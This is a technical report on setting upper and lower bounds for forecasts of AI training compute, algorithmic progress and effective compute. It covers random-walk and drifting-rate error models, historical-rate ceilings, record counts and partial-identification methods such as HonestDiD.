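# Upper and lower bounds on AI compute, data and algorithmic trends when growth rates change

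## What a bound on an AI trend claims

Much forecasting of artificial intelligence (AI) extends trends in the computing power ("compute"), data and algorithms that developers use to build AI systems. This compute goes largely to training, which adjusts a system to fit a large body of data. Forecasters measure training compute in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks these inputs, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. It estimates that the largest known training run, for the mid-2025 model Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. A forecaster might reason from these figures that compute grows no faster than 6x a year, so no training run will pass 4×10^30 FLOP before mid-2030.

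That is a one-sided bound, a claim that a quantity will not exceed a maximum, or not fall below a minimum, either for certain or with a stated probability. The 6x comes from a few years of data, and the claim holds only if investors, researchers and chipmakers don't start behaving very differently than they did in those years. It depends on this even though it looks more modest than an ordinary forecast, since the forecaster only has to rule out some growth rates and doesn't have to predict the actual one.

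### Growth rates and effective compute

In this report, a growth rate is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of a quantity. Growth of 3x a year is a log rate of about 1.1, and 5x a year is about 1.6. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) also gives 5x a year as a doubling every 5.2 months and as 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. Log rates are convenient because the log rate of a product is the sum of the log rates of the quantities multiplied.

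Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also measures it as the gain in capability from a fixed amount of compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. Suppose a developer's largest run takes 10^26 FLOP this year and 4×10^26 next year, while algorithms improve 3x. Next year's run is then equivalent to 12×10^26 FLOP with this year's algorithms, and the natural log growth rates add (1.4 + 1.1 = 2.5).

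*From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better hardware, larger investment and better algorithms to estimate that effective compute grows about 10x a year, and warns that the uncertainties in these factors compound. The algorithmic factor is the most uncertain, with published estimates ranging from 3x to 60x a year according to *The Closing Window* (2026). An upper bound on physical compute therefore does little to constrain effective compute without a bound on algorithmic progress as well.

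Data is not a separate factor in the product. Larger training runs need larger datasets, so data matters mainly as a limit on how much compute a developer can use effectively. Better data can also let a model learn more from the same compute, which looks the same in the figures as a better algorithm.

### Four sources of a bound

The simplest kind of bound, a historical-rate bound, extends the highest or lowest growth rate seen so far. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6x in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, so a forecaster using this method would put future growth between 2.5x and 6x a year. But growth could still move outside that range. In 2024 Epoch AI compared growth in AI training compute, then about 4x a year, with the peak growth of mobile phones (2x), solar capacity (1.5x) and human genome sequencing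 (3.3x). A ceiling taken from any of those technologies would have been too low for AI. Growth can also fall below a historical floor. In an early projection, Epoch AI noted that compute had commonly doubled every 20 months or so, and suggested that the doubling time might become substantially longer once budgets grew only as fast as the economy.

An interval bound is one end of a statistical interval, such as the 6x in the opening claim. A confidence interval shows the uncertainty in an estimated average, here the average growth rate since 2020. A prediction interval gives a range for a value not yet observed, and it is wider because single years vary around the average. The opening claim uses a confidence interval as if it were a prediction interval. The test of either is coverage, the share of cases in which a stated bound or interval holds. A 90% interval usually leaves 5% on each side,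 so its upper end alone should hold about 95% of the time.

Forecasters derive a supply limit from the maximum available amount of a resource such as power, chips, money or text, without using past growth. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that a network of American data centres could draw 2 to 45 gigawatts for one training run by 2030, enough for 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 FLOP. It concluded overall that runs of about 2×10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible by then. That figure is better read as a lower bound on what is possible than as a ceiling, because Epoch AI chose conservative estimates of each supply to find out what developers could do. It added that a buyer willing to pay for new power stations three to five years ahead could get significantly more power. To set a ceiling, a forecaster needs generous estimates of supply.

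A requirement bound is a claim that a given amount of compute would be enough for some AI capability. The best-known example is the "biological anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy. It used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Epoch AI later derived a requirement from scaling laws, which relate a model's size and data to its performance. Epoch called the result a "soft-upper bound" because someone may find a method that needs less compute, so the true requirement is probably lower.

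Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the bound assumes its own conclusion, because the architecture in question may never produce human-level intelligence, however much compute it gets. Holden Karnofsky, then also at Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that something not too far from current methods was a strong contender to produce it, and that developers would have decades to find improvements. Measuring growth rates cannot settle this dispute, which is about whether the compute would be enough at all.

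### From a rate to a date

A rate, a level and a date are different quantities, and one formula links them. If a quantity stands at L₀ today and grows at a constant log rate g, it reaches a level L after

years = ln(L / L₀) / g

which is the gap in logarithms divided by the log rate. The table starts from the 5×10^26 FLOP of Grok 4 and shows how high compute climbs in five years, and how long it takes to reach 2×10^29 FLOP.

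| Growth a year | Log rate | Level after 5 years (FLOP) | Years to 2×10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6x | 1.79 | 3.9×10^30 | 3.3 |
| 5x | 1.61 | 1.6×10^30 | 3.7 |
| 4x | 1.39 | 5.1×10^29 | 4.3 |
| 2.5x | 0.92 | 4.9×10^28 | 6.5 |

A maximum growth rate gives the highest level a trend can reach by a given date and the earliest date it can reach a given level. If compute grows no faster than 6x a year, it cannot reach 2×10^29 FLOP before late 2028. A minimum growth rate gives the lowest level and the latest date, so if compute grows at least 4x a year, it will reach 2×10^29 FLOP by late 2029. The latest date is less reliable than the earliest because the wait is inversely proportional to the growth rate. Halving the rate, measured in doublings per year, doubles the wait, and if growth might stop altogether, there is no latest date.

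For this reason, a requirement bound does not by itself limit when a capability will arrive. If 2×10^29 FLOP would suffice for some capability, it arrives by a certain year only if compute keeps growing at some minimum rate until then. Cotra stated this condition in a passage that Karnofsky's reply quotes, where she wrote that her model assumes algorithms, spending and compute prices follow a "business-as-usual" trajectory. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky used her report to say that he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. He put the probability of its arrival by then at about 50%, so he gave 2060 about an even chance of being wrong as a latest date.

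A correct bound on a growth rate can also lead to a wrong date. Suppose physical compute never grows faster than 6x a year, and a capability needs 2×10^29 FLOP with today's algorithms. Physical compute alone would take at least 3.3 years to reach that requirement. But if algorithms improve 3x a year, effective compute can grow 18x a year and reach it in 2.1 years. A forecaster who applied only the bound on physical compute would expect the capability more than a year too late.

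The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* converts a slower growth rate into later dates. If training compute grows three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, as the essay assumes, the progress of about six years of recent scaling would take 20 to 25 years. A limit on a level can also be converted into a date. Epoch AI found that training runs had been getting 1.4x longer each year and argued that runs beyond about nine months make little economic sense. If the trend continues, developers will reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Longer runs had accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so reaching the limit could slow compute growth unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

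### How growth rates change

The formula assumes a constant growth rate, g. A growth rate is stationary if its average and spread stay the same over time, and non-stationary otherwise. Real series depart from constant growth in four ways, and a bound that holds under one may fail under another.

The mildest case is an accumulation of shocks. In a random walk with drift, a series moves each year by an average step plus a random shock, and each shock shifts the level permanently. If a delayed data centre leaves compute at half its expected level one year, and growth then returns to its usual average, compute stays at half the old trend line indefinitely. The growth rate is still stationary, but the level has no fixed trend line to return to.

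When a growth rate drifts, its average shifts from year to year, perhaps because the supply of researchers or capital is slowly changing. Each shift also affects every later year, so the highest rate of the past decade is not a reliable maximum.

A structural break is a sudden, lasting change in a growth rate. Breaks are hard to identify even afterwards. Epoch AI found that whether the best fit for frontier training compute showed a slowdown in 2018 depended on whether the data included two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI also found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four capability metrics. Two separate trends, one for "reasoning" models (which work through intermediate steps before answering) and one for other models, fitted best overall. But several other accelerating curves also fitted well on any single metric, so the data did not determine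 a precise growth rate.

Lastly, a rate can respond to the progress it drives. Karnofsky described one feedback loop, in which profitable AI attracts investment that makes AI better and more profitable. In another, AI speeds up AI research. The non-profit METR examined internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but called that share very uncertain and allowed that the earlier pace may have been unusually low. If it was,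 some of the apparent feedback would be a return to normal.

Feedback can also slow AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as the result of compute spent on experiments, so slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports a similar concern with a different finding, that efficiency gains depend on the scale of compute.

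If compute growth and algorithmic progress speed up and slow down together, forecasters cannot combine their bounds as if the two were independent. Suppose each logarithmic growth rate has a 5% chance of exceeding its upper bound. If the two rates are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, their sum has about a 1% chance of exceeding the sum of the bounds. If they move in step, that chance is 5%.

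### What the trend lines leave out

Most trend lines model an input as a function of time alone. The effects of any other causes end up in the fitted rate or in the residual, which is the part of a change that remains after subtracting the measured causes.

Investor sentiment is the obvious omission. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that companies may cut spending sharply if their investments fail to earn revenue, and that the 5x annual growth in training compute would then slow substantially. They also note that research and development takes most of AI companies' compute spending, whereas the usual series counts only the training runs of finished models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites growth in laboratory headcount of roughly 140% a year since the release of ChatGPT. Past algorithmic progress therefore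 reflects a hiring boom, and a forecaster who extends the trend assumes, usually without saying so, that the boom or some substitute for it will continue. Data quality is even harder to track because it has no agreed unit.

Secrecy also affects the estimates. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Infobae reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published earlier because METR included unreleased models. Secrecy also makes the starting point L₀ uncertain. If an undisclosed run is four times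 the size of the largest known one, every date in the table moves earlier, by about ten months at 5x growth a year.

Forecasters have had few chances to find out how much such omissions matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, observes that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check its calibration against and independent validation of its influential models. The evidence therefore needs to show which bounds on a rate, a level or a date still hold as often as claimed, and for how many years ahead, when unrecorded causes shift the growth rates.

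## How forecast errors grow when growth rates change

To set a bound from past growth, a forecaster has to judge how far the outcome could end up from the trend. That depends mostly on how long the effect of a shock lasts. A shock may pass within the year, shift the level permanently, or change the growth rate. Errors grow faster with the forecast horizon in each successive case.

Let y be the natural logarithm of a quantity such as training compute, so that the yearly change in y is the growth rate. The forecaster extends the trend τ years ahead, and the error is the actual y minus the forecast y. An error of 0.69 means the quantity is twice as high as forecast. The variance is the average squared error. Its square root, the standard deviation, gives the typical size of an error.

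### A fixed trend with passing noise

In the simplest model, y follows a straight line and each year's value misses the line by some random noise:

y(t) = φ + γt + u(t)

Here φ is the height of the line, γ is the growth rate, and u is noise drawn independently each year with standard deviation σ. If a forecaster knew φ and γ, their error would be the target year's u, so its variance would be σ² whether the target was one year ahead or fifty.

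In practice the forecaster has to estimate the line from T past values. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, give the resulting error variance as approximately

σ²(1 + 4/T + 12τ/T² + 12τ²/T³)

The 1 is the noise in the target year, and 4/T comes from uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term comes from error in the estimated slope, which puts the forecast further off with every year, so this error grows with τ and its variance with τ². The remaining term arises because errors in height and slope are correlated. Every term except the 1 shrinks as the record gets longer.

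### A random walk with drift

For a random walk with drift, call the average step μ and the yearly shock n:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derive the forecast error for this model. The forecaster starts from the latest value and adds τ times the estimated average step, which is the mean of the last m yearly changes. The actual value will be the latest value plus τ times the true average step, plus all the shocks that arrive along the way. Subtracting one from the other leaves

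error = τ × (true average − estimated average) + (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_τ)

If the shocks are independent and each has variance K², the τ future shocks together have variance τK². The estimated average is a mean of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m, and multiplying the estimate by τ multiplies its variance by τ². The two parts are independent, because past shocks distort the estimate and future shocks distort the outcome. Their variances therefore add up to

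K²(τ + τ²/m)

The two terms are equal when τ = m. When the forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back, error in the estimated average therefore contributes more to the forecast error than future shocks do. The average is also sensitive to an unusual value at either end of the record, because the yearly changes add up to the difference between the last value and the first.

The forecaster must also estimate K from the same m changes. Farmer and Lafond account for this by replacing the normal distribution with a Student's t distribution that has m − 1 degrees of freedom. The t distribution assigns a higher probability to large errors when the record is short.

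Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, showed that when forecasters have to estimate the parameters, the forecast variance grows with the square of the horizon under both models. Clements and Hendry point out that this result assumes a record of fixed length. If the record lengthens along with the horizon, the random walk has by far the larger errors, so the choice of model can still matter at long horizons.

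They also simulated what happens when a forecaster picks the wrong model, using 100 observations, growth of 2.5% per period and shocks of 5%. When they fitted a fixed line to random-walk data, the usual formula gave a standard error of 0.04 percentage points for the growth rate, but the estimates actually varied by about 0.51. When they fitted a random walk to data with a fixed trend, the formula gave 0.71 and the actual figure was 0.07. Wrongly assuming a fixed trend therefore makes the bounds much too tight. Wrongly assuming a random walk makes them much too loose, which is the safer mistake for anyone who needs a bound to hold.

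Real data don't always show which model is right. Using British national income data from 1870 to 1993, Clements and Hendry found that the fixed-trend model's forecast intervals were generally too narrow and the random-walk model's were too wide. But the fixed-trend model gave more accurate forecasts 75 and 100 years ahead.

### A drifting rate

Both models so far have a constant average growth rate. Suppose instead that the average itself moves by a random amount w each year, with standard deviation q:

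y(t) = y(t−1) + μ(t) + n(t), where μ(t) = μ(t−1) + w(t)

A change in the rate next year affects growth in all τ years of the forecast. A change the year after affects τ − 1 years, and a change in the final year affects only that year. The combined effect on the level is

τw₁ + (τ−1)w₂ + … + w_τ

and because the changes are independent, its variance is q² times the sum of the squares from 1 to τ², which is

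q²τ(τ+1)(2τ+1)/6

This term is added to K²(τ + τ²/m). At long horizons it is close to q²τ³/3, so doubling the horizon multiplies it by nearly eight. Farmer and Lafond note that a varying average can easily produce squared errors that grow faster than τ². Double exponential smoothing, a standard method in statistical software, lets both the level and the slope vary over time. Its error formula in SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* also gives each shock more weight the longer it has had to act.

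A drifting rate causes a further error because the average of the past m years is out of date. The latest change in the rate is missing from m − 1 of the m years, the change before that from m − 2, and so on. This lag adds q²τ²(m−1)(2m−1)/(6m) to the variance. Forecasters can reduce this error by giving older data less weight, which Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price (2012) found useful when structural change is ongoing. However, less of the noise then averages out.

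### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose the log growth rate of training compute has averaged 1.5 a year over the past eight years, or about 4.5x growth a year, and the yearly noise K is 0.5. The median forecast for five years ahead is then e^7.5 times today's level, or about 1,800 times.

Under a random walk with drift, the error variance is 0.25 × (5 + 25/8) = 2.03, and the standard deviation is 1.43. A one-sided 95% bound with seven degrees of freedom lies 1.89 standard deviations above the median, or 2.70 in natural logarithms, so it is about 15 times the median forecast. If the forecaster knew K exactly, the bound would lie 1.64 standard deviations above the median and be about 10 times the median forecast.

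If the average rate drifts with q = 0.2, the variance increases by 0.04 × 55 = 2.2, which more than doubles it. With the same t multiplier, kept for simplicity, the bound rises to about 49 times the median. That figure is too low, because the eight-year average also lags the drifting rate. The lag adds another 2.19 to the variance and raises the bound to about 120 times the median.

The table gives the 95% upper bound as a multiple of the median forecast at several horizons. The fixed-trend bounds are calculated for nine yearly values and σ = 0.35, the noise level at which yearly changes also have a standard deviation of 0.5.

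| Years ahead | Fixed trend | Random walk with drift | Drifting rate, lag ignored | Drifting rate, lag included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 15 | 49 | 120 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 89 | 5,900 | 31,000 |

The choice of model makes little difference to a forecast one year ahead. At ten years, if the growth rate drifts, the upper bound is so high that it rules out almost no outcomes.

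Even if the average growth rate stays constant, a five-year bound of 15 times the median may be too low. Farmer and Lafond also consider the case where part of each shock carries over into the next year's growth. With the carry-over that best matched their data on other technologies, the bound in this example would be about 33 times the median.

Eight years of data can't show whether q is 0 or 0.2. Drift of that size would raise the expected spread of the yearly rates only from 0.50 to about 0.56, and an estimate of the spread from eight values is typically off by a quarter or more. So the forecaster has to choose q largely on judgement, and the choice decides whether the bound is 15 or 120 times the median. Koop, Osiewalski and Steel found a similar problem in *Bayesian Long-Run Prediction in Time Series Models*. Changing the priors, the explicit assumptions a Bayesian forecaster starts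 from, could have a large effect on the predictions even when it barely changed the conclusions about the past.

The same uncertainty looks much smaller when the forecaster states it as a rate. Over five years, the random-walk bound allows average growth of 7.7x a year, and the drifting-rate bound without the lag allows 9.8x. These rates are fairly close, but the resulting levels differ by a factor of more than three.

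Dates behave differently again. Suppose the question is when compute will reach 1,800 times today's level, which the median forecast puts at five years. Under the random walk, the 95% upper bound on the level reaches that target after 3.6 years and the 95% lower bound after 7.4 years. With q = 0.2, and still ignoring the lag, the corresponding figures are 3.3 and 13.7 years. Drift barely changes the earliest date but nearly doubles the wait until the latest one. For any target above about 3,700 times today's level, the lower bound never gets there, because the uncertainty eventually grows faster than the trend. Drift thus makes latest dates even less reliable than they are at a constant rate. (The earliest dates are themselves slightly too confident, since compute could pass the target sooner and then fall back.)

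### Using the highest past rate as a ceiling

A historical-rate bound takes the highest growth rate on record as the maximum, so it does not require choosing K and q. Its reliability depends on whether past and future rates are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same set of rates is equally likely. If they are, a future rate is no more likely to be high or low than a past one.

Under exchangeability, the highest of nine rates is equally likely to fall in any of the nine years. The chance that next year's rate exceeds the highest of the past eight is therefore 1/9, or 11%. With five future years, the chance that the highest of the thirteen rates falls in the future is 5/13, or 38%. These results hold for any distribution of rates, as long as there are no ties.

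Engineers have long used this rule. In *The Theory of Exceedances*, Rich (1968) applied it for NASA to peak winds on the launch pad at Cape Kennedy. With 17 years of records, the chance that the next four years would all stay at or below the highest recorded wind was 17/21, or 81%. By this rule, a forecaster who wants 95% confidence in a ceiling needs 19 years of records to cover one future year and 95 to cover five, and AI compute has no record nearly that long. NIST (1994), the American standards institute, warned designers about relying on the worst case of the past, since for many phenomena later years are bound to exceed it.

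How often a historical ceiling on growth fails depends on how long growth rates persist. Suppose a forecaster bounds compute five years ahead by assuming that growth won't average more than the highest annual rate of the past eight years. One record year won't necessarily break this bound, because the level of compute depends on the average rate over all five years. If annual rates are independent and come from the same normal distribution, good and bad years mostly cancel, and the average exceeds the ceiling only about 2% of the time. If growth instead settles at one new rate from that distribution for all five years, the chance is 1/9, or about 11%, because the five years amount to a single draw.

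In the invented example, the highest of eight past rates would on average be about 2.2, or 9x a year. Used as an upper bound on five-year growth, 9x a year is looser than the random-walk bound of 7.7x and slightly tighter than the drifting-rate bound of 9.8x.

An upward drift in growth rates removes the guarantee on how often the bound fails, because later years tend to have higher rates and the orderings are no longer equally likely. If the average rate rises by 0.2 every year, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5, the chance that next year's rate exceeds all of the past eight rises from 11% to about 44%. The chance that at least one of the next five years exceeds those eight rises from 38% to more than 95%. With a steeper rise, a new record every year becomes almost certain, so no maximum failure rate holds for every possible drift.

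A structural break has the same effect, but more abruptly. If the average log rate jumps from 1.5 to 2.5 just after the forecast, the five-year average exceeds the highest past rate about 78% of the time instead of 2%. That is a large break, but Epoch AI's figures for AI chip sales contain one nearly as large in the other direction, from 6x to 2.5x a year. A downward break makes the lower bound likely to fail, but not the upper bound. Past rates contain no information about the size of a future break, so the forecaster cannot calculate how often such a bound will fail. Clements and Hendry leave breaks outside the scope of their analysis for this reason, but say breaks are probably one of the main causes of forecast failure.

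Forecasters can partly check whether rates are exchangeable by counting how often the series has set a new record. *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* (Glick, 1978) explains that the nth value in a random sequence is a record high with probability 1/n, so a sequence of 65 years should contain 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/65 = 4.76 record highs on average. Glick counted record highs and lows in Vancouver's monthly rainfall, reading each series forwards and backwards, and found an average of 4.77. Athletes break records much more often than the rule predicts because training and recruitment keep improving.

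The test is weak on short series, however. Eight exchangeable growth rates would contain 2.7 records on average and five or more about 6% of the time, so a forecaster would need six record years out of eight to reject exchangeability at the usual 5% level. A steady rise of 0.2 a year with noise of 0.5 would usually produce fewer than six, even though it makes the ceiling nearly worthless over five years.

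### Several inputs with a shared cause

A bound on effective compute has to combine the errors of several inputs. Suppose a forecast has three components, such as spending, hardware efficiency and algorithms, and the log error in each has a standard deviation of 0.3 by the end of the forecast period. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the combined error has a standard deviation of √(3 × 0.09), or about 0.52. If one hidden factor, such as investor enthusiasm, moves all three errors together, their standard deviations add to 0.9.

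For normal errors, a 95% upper bound is about 2.4 times the median in the independent case and 4.4 times the median with the hidden factor. If a forecaster assumes independence when the hidden factor is present, their supposed 95% bound of 2.4 times the median will hold only about 83% of the time.

Farmer and Lafond assume independence when they estimate the chance that solar power will become cheaper than a rival technology. A shared cause would affect their forecast less because they are forecasting the difference between two log costs, and a shock that moves both costs equally cancels out. But the log of effective compute is the sum of the logs of its components, so the effects of a shared shock add up.

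Another approach is to bound each of the three components separately and add the bounds. If each bound holds 95% of the time, all three hold together at least 85% of the time, however the components are related. In the worst case, the failures never coincide and the three 5% risks add up to 15%. The bound on the total holds whenever all three separate bounds do, so it also holds at least 85% of the time. The forecaster can raise this minimum to 95% by setting each separate bound at about 98.3%.

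This guarantee is useful because it does not require estimating how the components are related, which is rarely possible with only a few years of data. But each bound must still hold as often as claimed. If the hidden factor also makes growth rates drift, all three bounds may be too tight at once, and adding them will not correct this.

### When the direction of an omitted factor is known

Sometimes a forecaster can't measure a cause but knows which way it pushes the trend. Knowing the direction alone can be enough to keep one bound valid, either the upper or the lower, but not both. Measuring the cause may not be enough to make a forecast, because the forecaster would also need its future values. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), for example, avoids this problem by taking future production as given when it predicts costs from accumulated production,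 which it describes as common practice.

Suppose an omitted factor contributes an average of z_past to the yearly growth rate during the years of data, and z_future during the forecast. The fitted rate already includes z_past. The forecast therefore has an extra error of

τ × (z_future − z_past)

If the forecaster knows that this difference can't be positive, the omission can only make the forecast too high. An otherwise sound upper bound will then hold at least as often as claimed, but the lower bound may fail much more often than claimed.

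Whether a trend that leaves out a factor is a lower or an upper bound depends on how the factor's contribution changes, not on whether the factor speeds up or slows down progress. For example, hiring more researchers presumably speeds up algorithmic progress, and the recent hiring boom has already raised the fitted rate. If hiring slows and nothing replaces it, algorithmic progress will fall below the trend, so the trend is a safe upper bound but not a safe lower bound.

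The case is simpler when the fitted series excludes the factor. A trend in physical compute excludes algorithmic progress, and developers can keep using their old algorithms if new ones are worse. Effective compute, measured against today's algorithms, will therefore be at least as high as physical compute alone would make it. So a valid lower bound on physical compute is also a lower bound on effective compute, and a valid latest date for physical compute to reach some level is also valid for effective compute. Upper bounds and earliest dates for physical compute may not hold for effective compute, because algorithmic progress can raise it higher and sooner.

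Farmer and Lafond use similar reasoning about coal power. Fuel made up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, and the price of coal had shown no long-term trend. If that price stays flat, even free power stations could not cut the total cost by more than 60%. More efficient plants could use less coal, but Farmer and Lafond estimate that even a spectacular improvement would only cut coal use by about half, which would still leave fuel costing a fifth of the original total. This lower bound doesn't depend on a forecast of how fast plant construction will improve, because the other costs can't fall below zero. It does depend on the price of coal staying flat, and the same reasoning gives no upper bound on the cost of coal power.

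This kind of argument fails when omitted factors push in opposite directions. Cuts in investment would slow the growth of effective compute, while wider use of AI in research would speed it up. Even a forecaster who is sure of both directions can't tell whether the trend is too high or too low without estimating which effect is larger.

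## Methods that limit how far future rates can move

A record of past growth, however long, doesn't limit future growth by itself. For any record of training compute up to 2026, and any number, there is a curve that passes through every recorded point and exceeds that number in 2027. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, make the general point that a relationship can't be estimated outside the range of the observed data without an extra assumption about how it behaves there. In a time series, every future year is outside that range.

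A forecaster can assume that one formula holds everywhere, that some property such as smoothness carries over from the past, or that a known mechanism such as a physical law governs both past and future. Pfister and Bühlmann take the second approach, assuming that a trend will be no more extreme in future than it has been so far.

The simplest method assumes that the trend's future slope stays within the range of its past slopes. An upper bound can then start from any past point and rise at the steepest past slope. The latest point gives the lowest such bound, called the historical-rate bound, because the trend can't have climbed faster than its steepest slope since any earlier point. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that no tighter bound follows from this assumption, since some curves that satisfy it come arbitrarily close to the bound. Their bound applies to the underlying trend, so a single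 noisy year can still fall outside it.

Another version limits how fast the slope changes, which can give very different bounds. Suppose Epoch AI's figures for AI chip sales, 6x growth in 2023 and 2.5x a year since 2024, were the whole record. If the slope must stay in its past range, sales could grow at most 6x a year, or about 7,800 times in five years. If instead the change in slope must stay in its past range, growth can't speed up, because the record contains a slowdown and no acceleration. The upper bound is then 2.5x a year, or 98 times in five years. But the slope could also keep falling by 0.88 a year in natural log terms, as it did between 2023 and 2024, which would shrink sales to about 1/5,000 of their present level over the same period.

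### Limiting departures from the trend

Economists have a more developed version of this approach, called partial identification. A quantity is partially identified when the data and assumptions confine it to a range rather than a single value. Manski and Pepper (2018), in *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, used partial identification to study gun laws in Virginia, Maryland and Illinois. Their "bounded-variation" assumptions limit how much outcomes may differ across time and place. For instance, one could assume that, without the law, two states' crime rates would have differed by at most a stated amount.

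Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, extended the idea to difference-in-differences studies. These compare the change in a group subject to a new policy with the change in a group outside it, and usually assume that the two would have moved in parallel without the policy. Rambachan and Roth let the trends diverge, but by a limited amount. Their software package, HonestDiD, offers two main limits:

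- The departure from parallel trends in any period after the policy is at most some multiple of the largest departure before it.
- The slope of the difference between the groups changes by at most a fixed amount from one period to the next.

The package then computes an interval that contains the true effect at least 95% of the time if the chosen limit holds. According to the survey *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), the intervals also tend to widen when the earlier departures are uncertain.

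Manski and Pepper, like Rambachan and Roth, designed their methods for causal inference, not forecasting. Forecasting AI trends has the same structure, because in both cases an analyst extends a trend into a period where nobody can observe it. But a policy study has a comparison group, whose changes reveal shocks that hit everyone. A forecaster of AI compute has no such group, so a limit that is reasonable in a policy study may be too tight for a forecast.

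For a forecast, the first limit keeps each year's growth rate within a fixed distance of the trend rate. The second lets the rate move further away every year, but only by a fixed step. If the step is at most 0.2, the log rate can be off by 0.2 in the first year, 0.4 in the second and 1.0 in the fifth. These add up to 3 log units, a factor of 20. In general, a maximum step of M allows a departure of

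M × τ(τ+1)/2

after τ years. The table shows how far the level can end up from the trend, in either direction, when both limits are 0.2.

| Years ahead | Rate stays within 0.2 of trend | Rate changes by at most 0.2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 5 | 2.7 times | 20 times |
| 10 | 7.4 times | 60,000 times |

Rambachan and Roth found the same effect in policy studies. In *An Honest Approach to Parallel Trends* (2019), an earlier version of their paper, they re-examined a study of a tax cut for French restaurants. The finding that profits rose in the first year held under a wide range of assumptions, but conclusions about the fourth year were more sensitive to them, because bias from diverging trends accumulates over time.

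The 0.2 limit differs from the drifting rate with a standard deviation of 0.2, for which the error formulas gave a probabilistic bound. A normally distributed drift of that size would exceed 0.2 in about a third of years, so the assumption would fail at least once in 85% of five-year periods. The upper bound of 20 times the trend would still fail only about 2% of the time, since the rate would have to rise by large steps early on and rarely fall back. Both figures leave out noise in single years and error in the starting rate. The bound can therefore hold even when the assumption fails, but a single large enough break would still violate it.

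In the invented example, where compute grows at a log rate of 1.5 per year, the trend reaches 1,800 times today's level after five years. If the rate can change by at most 0.2 each year, compute after five years could be anywhere from 90 to 36,000 times today's level. It could reach 1,800 times in 3.8 years at the earliest. There is no latest date, because if the rate falls by 0.2 every year, compute peaks at 134 times today's level after seven years and then declines.

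### Where the limit comes from

A limit set as a multiple of past departures from the trend depends on how much growth varied in the past, even though it looks more objective than picking a number. Suppose compute had grown between 4.5x and 5.5x in every recorded year, around a trend of 5x. The largest past departure would be about 0.1 in natural logs. If future departures could be no larger, compute five years ahead would have to stay within a factor of 1.7 of the trend.

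*Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) warns against this choice in policy studies. When the departures before a policy happen to be small, the permitted range shrinks towards a point and can exclude the true value, because the later departure may still be large. A fixed limit chosen by the researcher avoids that problem, but it is valid only if it is wide enough to include the actual departure.

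HonestDiD also accepts sign restrictions. If a forecaster is sure that growth can only slow down, the trend is already the upper bound, and only the lower bound requires a limit on how much the growth rate can change each year.

### The breakdown value

Analysts who can't agree on a limit can ask how large the limit must be before a conclusion fails. Rambachan and Roth call this the breakdown value. HonestDiD's worked example estimates the effect of the 2014 expansion of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme, on the share of low-income childless adults with insurance. If later departures from parallel trends are no larger than the largest earlier one, the 95% interval for the first-year effect runs from 1.7 to 7.2 percentage points. If they can be up to twice as large, the interval runs from −0.1 to 8.8 points and includes zero. The breakdown value for the claim that coverage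 rose is therefore about 2.

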